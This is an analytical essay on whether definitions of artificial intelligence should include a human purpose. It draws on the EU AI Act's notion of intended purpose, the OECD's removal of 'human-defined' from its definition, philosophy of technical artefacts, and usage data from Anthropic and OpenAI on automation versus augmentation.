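Under Recital 12 of the EU AI Act, a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a specific context. The European Commission gives the example of a company's virtual assistant. Its objectives might be to answer questions about a set of documents with high accuracy and few failures, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks. The objectives are internal to the system. A developer can encode them directly, for example as a cost function to minimise, or they can be implicit, so that people have to infer them from the system's behaviour. The intended purpose also includes the setting in which the system is used. To achieve it, the company may have to limit the length and format of the documents, restrict questions to the assistant's subject, write instructions, and fit the assistant into the way staff already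 deal with customers.

A system can meet its objectives and still fail its purpose. Suppose a clerk needs six minutes to look up the answer to a customer's question, and just as long to check an answer from a machine. One assistant answers 95 questions out of 100 correctly but gives no sign of which five are wrong. The clerk has to check them all and spends 600 minutes, the same as without any assistant. A more cautious assistant answers 80 correctly and passes the other 20 to the clerk, who spends 120 minutes on them. An engineer who counts correct answers would pick the first assistant, but the department would be much better off with the second.

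### What purpose does in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The evidence for that use is what the provider writes in instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider is a company or public body that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. According to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, the concept comes from EU product safety law. It makes sense there because a ladder maker should answer for a ladder that breaks under a climber, but less obviously for one that someone used as a bridge.

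Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose helps decide whether it faces strict duties. A model that predicts missed payments is high-risk if its provider intends it for judging loan applicants, but probably isn't if the provider intends it only for timing reminder letters. The Act also defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and by that standard the cautious assistant outperforms the one that scores 95. Misuse means use outside the intended purpose, and a later change that alters a system's purpose can count as a substantial modification.

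Lawmakers wrote purpose into the Act's definitions of some kinds of AI. An emotion recognition system, for instance, is an AI system "for the purpose of" identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as facial images. So they had no general objection to purpose in definitions, but they kept it out of the one that decides whether the Act applies.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, follow the same order. A system must first qualify as an AI system, and only then does its intended purpose matter. One practical advantage is that a provider can't turn an AI system into ordinary software by rewriting its instructions and brochures, though it can sometimes avoid the high-risk class that way. The Commission doesn't always keep to this order. Its earlier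 guidelines exclude software "solely intended for" descriptive analysis, such as a sales dashboard, from the definition of an AI system.

The new definition of a safety component doesn't depend on purpose alone. In the amended text, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a component qualifies if it has a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. Under Recital 7 of the amending law, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the provider determines the safety function, and systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience don't have one. Those purposes are close to the ones Dahlke assigns to AI in general. A program that runs a crane only to save labour would therefore have no safety function, but it would still be a safety component because its failure could make the crane drop its load on someone.

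### How "human-defined" disappeared

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Its member countries revised this in 2023 to "explicit or implicit objectives", without any mention of humans. The EU made the same change. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *TITLE I*, contained "human-defined", but the final Act uses the OECD's newer phrase. Dahlke's table of definitions dates the revised OECD wording to 2019, which hides the change. An official body had just removed the reference to humans from its definition of AI, which would have been a good example of the neglect Dahlke's essay is about.

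The OECD explained the revision by pointing to a scientific consensus that developers don't always program objectives directly. One of its examples is a self-driving system that follows traffic rules but does not "know" that the rules exist to protect lives. Another is ChatGPT, which acquired its objectives partly by imitating human-written text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

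In its later explanation, the OECD sorted objectives into four groups that can overlap. A developer may state the objective outright, as in a game-playing program. It may be implicit in rules, such as "If the traffic light is red, stop." It may be implicit in training data, in which case the engineer may not know what it is. Or the objective may not be fully known at the start, as when a recommender system gradually learns a user's tastes.

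The older wording would have fit poorly with systems that learn their objectives from data. If a company's chatbot had learned a goal that nobody wanted, the company could have argued that the chatbot was not an AI system because no human had defined that goal. The revision closed this gap, which mattered because regulators have particular reason to care about such chatbots.

The OECD lost less than it seems by dropping "human-defined" from its definition, because a human-defined objective is not a purpose. In the regression from the previous section, a person chose to minimise the squared error, so the objective is human-defined, but that doesn't explain why the shop wants a forecast. Still, "human-defined" was the definition's only mention of people. The same revision replaced "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" with a plain statement that systems vary in autonomy,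 which removed the implied reference to a designer. EU lawmakers kept "designed to" in their definition.

The OECD's explanatory memorandum brings people back in, stating that the setting of objectives can always be traced to a human who started the development process. This is weaker than the 2019 wording. If engineers may not know which objectives are implicit in the data, the person who began the project may never have chosen the system's objective. Tracing the system to that person does give regulators someone to hold responsible, but the OECD deliberately kept responsibility out of the definition and leaves it to other rules.

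### Structure, function and use plans

Philosophers of technology have a non-legal argument for including purpose. Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers, two Dutch philosophers, hold that technical artefacts have a dual nature because each is a physical structure and also has a function, which depends on people's intentions. You can't derive a description of the function from a description of the structure, or the reverse. You can't tell from a complete list of a clock's gears that people want to know the time, or from the phrase "tells the time" whether the clock uses gears, a quartz crystal or a shadow on a stone.

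*Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) applies Kroes's distinction to AI. It treats an AI system as a machine-learning system plus its functional characteristics, meaning the goals it contributes to or the task it fulfils. On this view, a hospital and an airport that use the same program to flag unusual images are using the same machine-learning system but two different AI systems.

Structure and purpose are harder to separate in software than in clocks. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* lists data sets, algorithms and technical requirements among an AI system's structural components, but a technical requirement is already something that somebody wants the system to do. Training mixes structure and purpose further. People labelled the emails from which a spam filter learned, so their idea of which emails are a nuisance shaped the numbers inside the filter.

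There is a bigger gap between the dual nature account and Dahlke's conclusion. Even if every artefact has a structure and a function, a word for artefacts may pick them out by only one of these. A diesel engine is an engine that ignites its fuel in a certain way, and nobody thinks this definition is incomplete because it leaves out whether the engine drives a ship or a generator. A lawnmower is for cutting grass, whether it runs on petrol, electricity or a person pushing. "Neural network" works like "diesel engine", and "spam filter" works like "lawnmower". People use "AI" both ways, for a family of techniques and for machines that take over certain work. So the dual nature account makes Dahlke's kind of definition reasonable but doesn't require it.

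The philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas describe more exactly how intentions give an artefact its function, using the idea of a use plan, a series of actions with the artefact that leads to some goal. In their account, designers devise both the object and its use plan, and pass the plan on to users. For the company's assistant, the plan for replying quickly and correctly to a customer might be to load the department's documents, type in the customer's question, check the answer and send it. The assistant's function is what it contributes to the plan's success, in this case finding the passage that answers the question.

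Houkes and Vermaas also require good reasons for believing that the artefact has this capacity. A manager who merely hopes that the assistant will predict next year's sales doesn't give it that function. They also require that the people who developed the plan chose the artefact for this capacity and told users how to use it. The AI Act contains a very similar legal idea. A provider's intended purpose is the use it describes to customers, and the Act defines instructions for use as the information given to them about the intended purpose and proper use.

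Some writers go further and make purpose part of what AI is. Noller (2024) argues for a teleological account (one based on ends), in which AI is extended human agency and has to be understood through human actions, purposes and intentions. This account can't replace a technical description, because other tools, such as hammers, also extend human agency, and a definition based on purpose alone would not distinguish AI from them.

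### What an assistant can do and what it is supposed to do

The fullest recent argument for defining AI systems by function concerns AI assistants. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Keeling, Gabriel, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) define an assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out actions on a user's behalf, in one or more domains and in line with the user's expectations. They say they are engineering a concept for ethical and political discussion, not reporting how people talk, so their definition is close to what Carnap called explication.

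Keeling and colleagues compare two ways of defining an AI assistant. Under a capability definition, an assistant is a system that *can* perform administrative tasks for its user, while under a functional definition it is a system that *ought* to perform them, where its function is roughly what its developers intend it to do. They use "ought" in a non-moral sense, and deliberately leave moral criteria, such as promoting the user's well-being, out of the definition because reasonable people disagree about how such systems should behave.

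One of their reasons for preferring function is that "assistant" is already the name of a social role. People are sales assistants because their job includes recommending products, not because they can recommend them, which many customers can do too. Their other reason is that a functional definition allows for malfunction. If an assistant is by definition a system that acts in line with its user's expectations, a system that sends an email its user would never have approved has stopped being an assistant. Under a functional definition, it is an assistant that has gone wrong, which is how most people would describe it.

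The email example proves less than Keeling and colleagues think. A shop assistant who once gives the wrong change can still count change, and a system that sends one bad email may still be able to send good ones. Capability definitions have a problem only with systems that fail most of the time. Such systems exist, and a researcher studying failed products has to be able to count them as AI, so the argument still holds for those cases.

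Keeling and colleagues' definition, like Dahlke's, has a technical part and a part about function, so it does not quite set function against capability. In their account, an agent can perceive an environment and act on it with some autonomy. A natural language interface is a technical feature, and they expect that in practice only systems built on large language models will have the language abilities they have in mind.

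Their reasons apply only partly to AI in general. The comparison with sales assistants does not help Dahlke much, because "assistant" names a role and "intelligence" names an ability. The argument from malfunction does help against definitions that compare machines with humans. A machine that gives foolish answers is not doing what would take intelligence in a person, so under those definitions it might not count as AI. The argument does not help against technical definitions, because a badly trained neural network is still a neural network, and we can tell that without knowing what it was for.

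### Systems that are for anything

Systems like ChatGPT are the most obvious difficulty for including purpose in a definition of AI. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI system as one based on a general-purpose model that can serve a variety of purposes. People use the same chatbot to write contracts, fix code and plan dinners, and it isn't clear what its purpose could be other than to do whatever the user likes.

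A natural reply is that purposes belong to systems and not to the models inside them. On this view, a general-purpose model is like sheet steel, which has no particular purpose until someone makes it into a car door or a filing cabinet. EU lawmakers took roughly this view. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The law's definition of such a model accordingly refers to the wide range of tasks it can perform competently and mentions no intended use.

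The reply works for the company's assistant but not for ChatGPT, which is a finished system that people use directly. Lawyers already face this problem. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot are automatically high-risk. It sets out the argument that users define the intended purpose because they decide what to do with the tool. That argument is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), under which the provider defines the purpose.

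In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats a system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently rule those uses out, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

This rule allocates duties sensibly, since it gives providers a reason to be specific. But it is a legal fiction about what people want. Selling a chatbot for "everything" does not mean a company intends it to be used to score borrowers, and a diffusion researcher who copied the rule would record purposes that nobody had.

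Dahlke could also reply that the purpose in the definition is very broad. Writing contracts, fixing code and planning dinners can all count as automating labour or augmenting intelligence, so a chatbot meets the purpose condition whichever of them its user has in mind. But the condition excludes very little. A washing machine automates labour and a pocket calculator augments intelligence, so the definition relies almost entirely on "infer concepts" to separate AI from other machines. Knowing that a system meets the condition also tells a researcher little about how it is used. A firm that buys fifty chatbot subscriptions has adopted one system with perhaps fifty purposes, so a researcher who wants to know what the firm is doing with AI will have to ask about tasks.

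### Whose purpose, and for how long

Even when a system has a narrow job, its maker, buyer and users may want different things from it. The department's customers, for example, never chose the assistant and just want their money back.

The usual solution is to specify which of these people's purposes counts. The AI Act uses the provider's, and Keeling and colleagues use the developers'. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) supports that choice by claiming that people make AI systems for some purpose and that the makers have the power to decide on their use. This claim holds for a bank that builds its own scorecard, but much less for a chatbot with millions of users. For diffusion research, the adopter is the better choice because the adoption rate is meant to count adopters' decisions to take up a technology.

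Dahlke's "and/or" makes it less important whose purpose counts. If the manager wants to replace clerks and a clerk wants help with the work, they disagree about the purpose, but both answers satisfy the definition. Disagreement affects whether the definition is met only when someone names a purpose that is neither. The definition can also leave out what customers want, though their interests may matter a great deal to the law, just as a definition of "prison" doesn't have to include what the prisoners want it for. In practice, though, a survey that sends one questionnaire to each firm records only the purpose given by whoever fills it in, and a manager's answer may have little to do with what happens at the clerk's desk.

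Purposes also change after a product goes on sale. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made this point in 1984 with the history of the bicycle. Athletic young men enjoyed the high-wheeled bicycles of the nineteenth century partly because riding them took nerve, while other people thought them dangerous. Some people saw the air tyre as a cure for vibration, but racing cyclists thought it unnecessary until riders using it began to win races. Pinch and Bijker use the term interpretive flexibility for the way different groups see different things in one artefact, and these views affect how engineers design it. Eventually the groups settle on one meaning, a stage Pinch and Bijker call closure.

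Use plans allow for some new uses, because users can make plans of their own. Someone who opens a paint tin with a screwdriver is following a plan, though not the designer's. EU law can shift responsibility for a new use to whoever introduces it. For example, a firm might use a chatbot to rank job applicants even though the chatbot's provider has clearly and consistently ruled out hiring decisions. The European Commission's draft points out that the firm may then take on the provider's obligations, because it has changed the intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

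Lawmakers have also stopped relying on intention alone. The 2026 amendment bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. According to Recital 12 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the ban on selling covers systems intended to generate such material. It also covers systems for which such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, if the provider has no adequate safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

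These solutions suit a regulator, who needs to know who is responsible today, but not someone measuring change over time. Suppose 30 of 100 firms buy an image-recognition program for a lobby display that reacts to visitors, and a year later 10 of them use the same program to count stock on their warehouse shelves. If a program counts as AI only when it is used to save labour or augment intelligence, the adoption rate rises from 0 to 10 per cent in a year when no firm bought any software. Chatbots make this problem worse because users can give them a new job with every message, so their purpose may never settle.

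### Finding a purpose in the records

A program's purpose can't be read from its code, but evidence of it can be found in contracts, instructions, sales material and requests for funding. An auditor would also have to look beyond the code, to the bank's records, to classify Poretschkin's scorecards. The AI Act makes purposes easier to find by counting only those the provider has stated.

Records of purpose are less trustworthy than records of how a program was built. A bank's development log describes work that was done, and another engineer could often repeat it. A statement of purpose is frequently a sales pitch or a legal precaution, which is why the European Commission wants authorities to weigh a provider's disclaimers against the rest of its presentation of the system. Researchers can instead look at how people use a system, but use is only evidence of purpose, since people often use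 software because their employer installed it.

### One purpose for AI, or one for each system

Many of these difficulties come from an ambiguity in Dahlke's definition. Dahlke requires a definition to state the human purpose of AI, which could mean the purpose of the technology as a whole or the purpose of each system that counts as AI.

If the purpose clause refers to the technology as a whole, most of the objections no longer apply. A light bulb used to warm chicks is still a light bulb, because light bulbs in general are for lighting rooms, and the lobby display is still AI, because AI in general is for automating labour or augmenting intelligence. Dahlke's wording fits this reading better, since the definition gives AI a purpose without mentioning a particular user. But on this reading only the technical sentence can decide whether a given firm has any AI, and the purpose clause describes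 what AI is mostly for.

If each system has to meet the purpose clause to count as AI, researchers must find out whose purpose matters and at what time. They would also lose information about firms that buy AI with no particular work in mind, as some probably do to impress investors or because a competitor did. A case-by-case test would leave those firms out of the data. A researcher who followed the AI Act's order would first identify AI systems on technical grounds, then record separately what each firm wanted its system for. The data would then show how many firms had no particular work in mind.

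## Automation and augmentation as the stated purpose

Dahlke bases the purpose clause on the argument that people want intelligent behaviour because it creates value, chiefly by raising productivity. A machine can raise productivity by taking over laborious tasks (automation), which leaves people time for harder ones, or by improving the way people work alongside it (augmentation). Both terms appear in the definition.

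Dahlke hedges this argument more than the resulting definition. Dahlke calls value the "most concrete" reason to want intelligent behaviour and productivity the "most immediate" form of value, which leaves room for other reasons, such as having an opponent at chess. The definition has neither qualification. It also refers to augmenting human *intelligence*, whereas the argument refers to automating or augmenting human *labour*, so the clause is broader than the argument for it. For example, a retired teacher who asks a chatbot how black holes form learns something but gets no work done, so only the definition's wording covers this use.

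Shortly before turning to economics, Dahlke quotes a much broader purpose from Hannay and McGinn, who wrote in the same 1980 issue of *Daedalus* as Brooks that technology's basic function is "the expansion of the realm of practical human possibility". Raising productivity is only one way to expand what people can do. It is a natural choice for someone who studies how AI spreads through an economy, but people may want AI for other reasons.

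### One lease, drafted two ways

A lawyer who drafts leases might use the same chatbot for automation one day and augmentation the next. The lawyer could type in the names, rent and term for a shop lease, ask the chatbot to write it and send the result to the landlord. This is automation, because the chatbot has drafted the lease in the lawyer's place. It would be augmentation if the lawyer wrote the lease, asked the chatbot which clauses a court might refuse to enforce, and rewrote those, because the lawyer would still be doing the drafting.

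The label also depends on whose work one looks at. If a trainee used to write the first drafts, a chatbot that writes them automates a large part of the trainee's job. The partner who negotiates with the landlord gets drafts sooner and can take on more clients, so for the partner the chatbot is closer to augmentation.

The management scholars Sebastian Raisch and Sebastian Krakowski, whom Dahlke cites for the two modes, argued in 2021 that firms cannot cleanly separate them. Popular management books were advising firms to prefer augmentation, and they replied that each mode tends to lead to the other. In the law firm, the lawyers might spend a year correcting the chatbot's leases and learning which instructions produce reliable drafts, after which the firm sends out standard leases unread. If the law on rent reviews later changes and the drafts start to contain mistakes, the lawyers have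 to work through them with the chatbot again. The modes also depend on each other at any one time, since automated drafting leaves the lawyers more hours for negotiation, where they may want the chatbot's help. Raisch and Krakowski warn that firms which pursue only one mode can get stuck in a cycle that is bad for them and for society.

Their argument is less of a problem for Dahlke, whose "and/or" accepts either mode, than for a researcher who asks each firm once whether its AI replaces people or helps them, because the answer may be wrong a year later.

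### Why economists keep the modes apart

Suppose each lease takes three hours to draft and three to negotiate. A lawyer who works 30 hours a week completes five leases. If a chatbot does all the drafting, the lawyer can complete ten. If clients want twice as many leases at the old price, each lawyer brings in twice as much money. If they want no more leases than before, the firm needs only half its lawyers. If the chatbot can also negotiate, the firm may need none.

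Negotiation is the bottleneck here, the task that limits output because nobody has automated it. The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that partial automation can raise workers' income because bottleneck tasks become more valuable, at least until a machine can do the whole job. Anthropic (2026) cites their work in the January edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its chatbot, Claude.

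The effect on workers also depends on which tasks are automated. In a framework that David Autor and Neil Thompson published in 2025, automating the less expert parts of a job leaves work that fewer people can do, so wages rise and employment falls. Automating the expert parts has the opposite effect. Anthropic applied this framework to its own data. People use Claude to plan itineraries, which leaves travel agents with printing tickets and collecting payments, so under this framework there might be more travel agents on lower pay. Property managers would lose their bookkeeping and keep their negotiations, so there might be fewer of them on higher pay. These predictions are rough, because Anthropic used years of schooling as a stand-in for expertise. Connecting wires to a circuit breaker requires little schooling, but Autor and Thompson would count it as expert work.

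In a 2025 study of American payrolls, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used Anthropic's split between automation and augmentation and found that employment of young workers had fallen in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, but not in those where they mostly use it for augmentation. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, describes few layoffs but reduced hiring. If that pattern is general, a study that looks only for layoffs will miss much of the effect.

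Dahlke's "and/or" is therefore convenient for deciding what counts as AI, but it hides the difference that matters most to a labour economist.

### How Anthropic sorts conversations

Anthropic publishes the most detailed public record of the two modes. Claude reads a sample of conversations and matches each to one of five patterns. In a *directive* conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth, as when the lawyer asks for a lease and sends it off. In a *feedback loop*, Claude does the task and the user reports problems, such as a wrong rent in clause 4. Anthropic counts both as automation. It counts the other three as augmentation: in *task iteration*, the lawyer and Claude work on the lease together; in *validation*, the lawyer asks for comments on a finished draft; and in *learning*, the lawyer asks what a break clause is.

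The shares on Claude.ai, the version that individuals use, have moved back and forth.

| | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations (part of automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

In February 2026 the augmentation share was 53 per cent, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. By contrast, companies that connect their own software to Claude through its API (a channel for programs rather than people) mostly delegate tasks to it. In its September 2025 edition, Anthropic classed 77 per cent of this use as automation. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the automation share of API traffic had since fallen sharply.

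Some of this movement may come from a change in how it was measured. Anthropic switched to a newer version of Claude for the classification between August and November 2025, the same period in which automation fell back. Anthropic notes that different models can classify differently, though usually only modestly, and suggests that new features such as memory may have encouraged people to collaborate more. The published shares are not enough to separate the two causes.

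Automation and augmentation are also hard to tell apart. Anthropic's example of a feedback loop, which it counts as automation, is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. But the words it finds typical of task iteration, which it counts as augmentation, include "edit", "rewrite" and "revise". API traffic is even harder to classify, because Anthropic sees each request and reply in isolation. If a company's software asks Claude to draft a reply to a customer and a clerk then rewrites it, Anthropic doesn't see the rewriting.

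The records partly support Raisch and Krakowski. Coding has been moving from Claude.ai, where people tend to work through problems with Claude, to the API, where workflows are more automated. Individual users, however, seem to move away from automation as they gain experience. Anthropic had suggested that experienced users would delegate more, but in February 2026 those who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to iterate and much less likely to give directive instructions. This difference may only reflect who stayed, since people who found Claude useless had left by then.

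In June, Anthropic (2026) published the newest edition, which focuses on what people take away from their conversations. Anthropic found that the choice of product strongly affects how much people delegate. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a tool built for longer independent work, the median session that produced one contained a single instruction from a person. The requests were similar, and presumably so were people's reasons for wanting the article. Anthropic's modes therefore describe how people interact with a system, and diffusion researchers should be careful about treating them as purposes.

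This is clearest with personal use, which made up about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends. More than 80 per cent of the conversations that produced creative writing were personal, and much of that writing was fan fiction, poetry and invented worlds. If someone asks for a story about a favourite character and reads it without comment, Anthropic would classify the conversation as automation because it is directive. But the reader probably had no plan to write the story, and the conversation saved nobody any labour. In November 2025 only 3 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai matched none of the five patterns. This is weak support for Dahlke's clause, because it means only that almost any conversation resembles one of the patterns.

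Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 users gets closer to purpose. It ended by asking what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half mentioned some form of collaboration or meaningful work, and just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. Many must have wanted both, which fits "and/or". But the question was about the economy, which invited answers about work. The respondents were also unusual, since about 30 per cent had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of American workers, and only 12 per cent were women.

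### What people ask ChatGPT for

ChatGPT has many more users than Claude and a different mix of them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of ChatGPT use, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. A smaller OpenAI model labelled each message, with up to ten earlier messages for context, so that no researcher read them. One label recorded whether the message seemed to be part of somebody's job, as "Rewrite this HR complaint" probably was and "does ice reduce pimples?" probably wasn't.

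The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53 per cent in June 2024 to 73 per cent in June 2025. Work messages grew from 213 million a day to 716 million, while other messages grew from 238 million to 1,911 million. New users do not explain most of the shift, because the share of work messages also kept falling among people who had signed up early.

If "human labor" meant only paid work, the first half of Dahlke's clause would exclude almost three quarters of these messages. But economists also recognise unpaid work at home, or home production, and Chatterji and colleagues argue that AI may affect it at least as much as paid work. A parent who asks AI to plan a week of school lunches is delegating unpaid labour. The question about ice and pimples fits the other half of the clause, because the person wants to know something. Most non-work use therefore fits Dahlke's clause,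 provided that "labor" includes housework and "intelligence" includes ordinary knowledge.

Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by what the user wanted back. Over the whole period, 49 per cent were *asking* for information or advice, 40 per cent were *doing*, in which the user wanted ChatGPT to produce something, and 11 per cent were *expressing*, in which the user wanted neither. Doing roughly corresponds to automation and asking to augmentation. Among work messages, 56 per cent were doing and 35 per cent asking. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found in newer data that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it.

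The newer data come from Signals, a regular release by OpenAI's economists that now covers July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that the work share in this series fell from 51.6 per cent to 32.2 per cent. The 2025 study also shows a large fall, but its levels differ from those in Signals, so figures are comparable only within a series. Comparing the 2025 study's final figure of 27 per cent with the newest Signals figure of 32.2 per cent would wrongly suggest that the work share had risen.

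Neither series covers all ChatGPT use. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the release covers accounts that individuals generally manage and leaves out enterprise accounts and the programming tool Codex, so it probably understates business use. The 2025 study also excluded users who gave their age as under 18, people without an account, deleted conversations and anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. People who write about the most private matters may well be among the most likely to delete conversations or opt out. Use also differs widely between companies' chatbots. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2 per cent of ChatGPT messages were about programming, compared with an earlier finding of 33 per cent for work-related conversations with Claude. A study of either chatbot alone would give a misleading picture of what people want from chatbots.

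Using a model to classify conversations adds further uncertainty. The researchers checked their classifiers against people's judgements of conversations in a public collection. The newsletter Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* points out that this check used only 149 conversations and that the human raters often disagreed with one another. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.46 for conversation topic, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two raters would have a kappa of about 0.46 if they agreed on 60 of 100 conversations and chance alone would have produced agreement on 26, since (0.60 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 0.46. With this much disagreement, there is often no settled human answer to check the model against.

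Rare uses are the hardest to measure. If 10 in 1,000 messages are about relationships, a classifier that finds all ten but also wrongly includes 1% of the rest will count about 20, double the true number. A classifier that instead missed some of the ten would count too few.

### Companions, games, cameras and pictures

Chatterji and colleagues found that 1.9 per cent of messages were about relationships and personal reflection and 0.4 per cent were games and role play. Another 2025 study, by Marc Zao-Sanders, ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI, based on examples collected by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles. Chatterji and colleagues think this sample is unrepresentative, which seems likely because people post about what they find striking. Still, about 2 per cent of 2.6 billion messages a day is more than 50 million, so companionship is too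 common to dismiss. The 11 per cent of messages that only express something is not a better estimate of companionship, because it includes greetings and idle chat.

A lonely person who tells a chatbot about a bad day may want advice, which would count as augmentation, or may just want company. Company is hard to classify as automation because the person isn't trying to save a carer's time, even though some people, such as paid carers, provide it for a living. Role play raises the same difficulty. A computer opponent or an invented character takes the place of a human player, but the user wants to keep playing rather than finish sooner.

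The clause "automate human labor" covers surveillance too easily. A railway station might compare the faces of 50,000 passengers a day with 10,000 photographs of wanted people. Calling this the automation of guards' labour would be misleading, because at one second per comparison a day's work would take guards almost 139,000 hours, and no station ever employed people to do it. The operator wants to find particular passengers, and the clause omits that purpose, which is what matters most to those passengers. How common such systems are cannot be measured from chatbot messages, because they run on cameras.

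Whether AI-generated art counts as automation or augmentation depends on the user. A café owner who generates a menu picture instead of paying an illustrator is automating labour. An illustrator who generates twenty rough compositions and paints one of them is augmenting their own work. An artist who exhibits a model's distorted hands because they look strange fits neither description well, since the artist had no task to hand over and "intelligence" is a poor word for what the model adds. OpenAI's figure for multimedia, 7.8 per cent of messages in 2026, can't be used to separate these groups, because it also includes requests to analyse images.

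Hannay and McGinn's "practical human possibility" would cover all of these uses, along with bicycles, telescopes and all software. AI's purpose might be defined more narrowly as doing, or helping people do, things that otherwise require a person's thought, skill or company. This covers the companion chatbot, the role-playing game, the station's cameras and the strange hands, but also a payroll program, since a clerk has to think to work out wages.

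But the purpose in Dahlke's present wording already fits the payroll program, and the definition relies on "infer concepts" to exclude it. The wider version would therefore cover more of what people do with chatbots without letting in much more ordinary software. Readers would also learn less from it about what any particular system is for. A researcher could make up for that by recording whether people use each system for paid work, study or private life, and whether they delegate to it, work with it or want something else.

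The wider wording, "things that otherwise take a person's thought," is also close to McCarthy's test of what would take intelligence in a person. The purpose clause would then depend on the same comparison with people that the technical sentence was written to avoid.

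## Comparison with people, and expectations that change

Describing AI as machines doing what otherwise takes human thought returns to the oldest way of defining it. Official bodies have mostly stopped comparing machines with people. But because the comparison ignores how a machine works, it can apply to machines built on techniques that nobody has invented yet, which a list of techniques can't.

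### Dartmouth, Turing and Kurzweil

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 towards two months' work by ten men. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to make machines use language, improve themselves, form concepts and solve "problems now reserved for humans". Dahlke uses concept learning to separate AI from older software, but it was one of several goals in the proposal.

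The sentence that writers usually quote as the group's definition comes from a mailing list at the back of the proposal. For the list's "present purpose", it defines the AI problem as building a machine whose behaviour "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". The list includes people who had taken part in the summer project, so its author, probably McCarthy, seems to have written it after the 1956 meeting, although Dahlke dates it to 1955.

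To apply McCarthy's definition, you imagine a person doing what the machine does and ask whether people would call that person intelligent. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1990 version, which Dahlke also quotes, covers machines that perform functions "that require intelligence when performed by people". It depends on what the task requires, not on what people would say about someone who did it. A pocket calculator meets Kurzweil's definition because long multiplication requires some intelligence. Whether it meets McCarthy's is less clear, because people rarely praise someone's intelligence for multiplying correctly on paper.

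In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator sends written questions to a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Writing prevents voice and appearance from affecting the result. Of the classic comparisons with people, this is the closest to an operational definition, but it is a poor one for counting firms that use AI, because a program that finds tumours in scans can't hold a conversation and would fail.

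The Turing test also rewards a machine for copying human weaknesses. In one of Turing's examples, the machine has to add 34,957 and 70,764, waits about half a minute and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, argues more generally that the test works best while machines are no better than people.

### Rochester's ordinary program

Another part of the Dartmouth proposal uses a different standard. Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM, wrote that a programmer using an ordinary computer, or "automatic calculator", writes a rule for every contingency and expects the machine to follow the rules "slavishly", with no originality or common sense. If the machine goes wrong because two rules conflict, the programmer is annoyed only at himself. Rochester wanted a machine with a little intuition that could make reasonable guesses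 and save the programmer much of this labour.

Rochester also had a theory of where originality comes from. People learn procedures for solving many problems from their culture, and they normally solve a problem by predicting what a familiar action will lead to. When no reasonable action works, they need a hunch, which Rochester described as something unexpected but not altogether reasonable. He thought controlled randomness might supply hunches but pure randomness would not, because a computer that executed a random number as an instruction once every 10,000 steps would soon produce chaos and probably stop.

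In this account, originality depends on what everyone already knows. The first person to solve a problem by an unusual method shows originality, but a student who learns it a year later doesn't.

### What stays fixed and what moves

Dahlke sees two advantages in these definitions for research on the spread of AI. They let the meaning of "AI" depend on time and context, because people's expectations of machines change with experience. They also use human behaviour as a consistent frame of reference, whereas techniques change too quickly for a technical definition to keep up. Dahlke admits that such judgements can be arbitrary and differ from person to person, but thinks they help with cases that technical criteria leave unclear.

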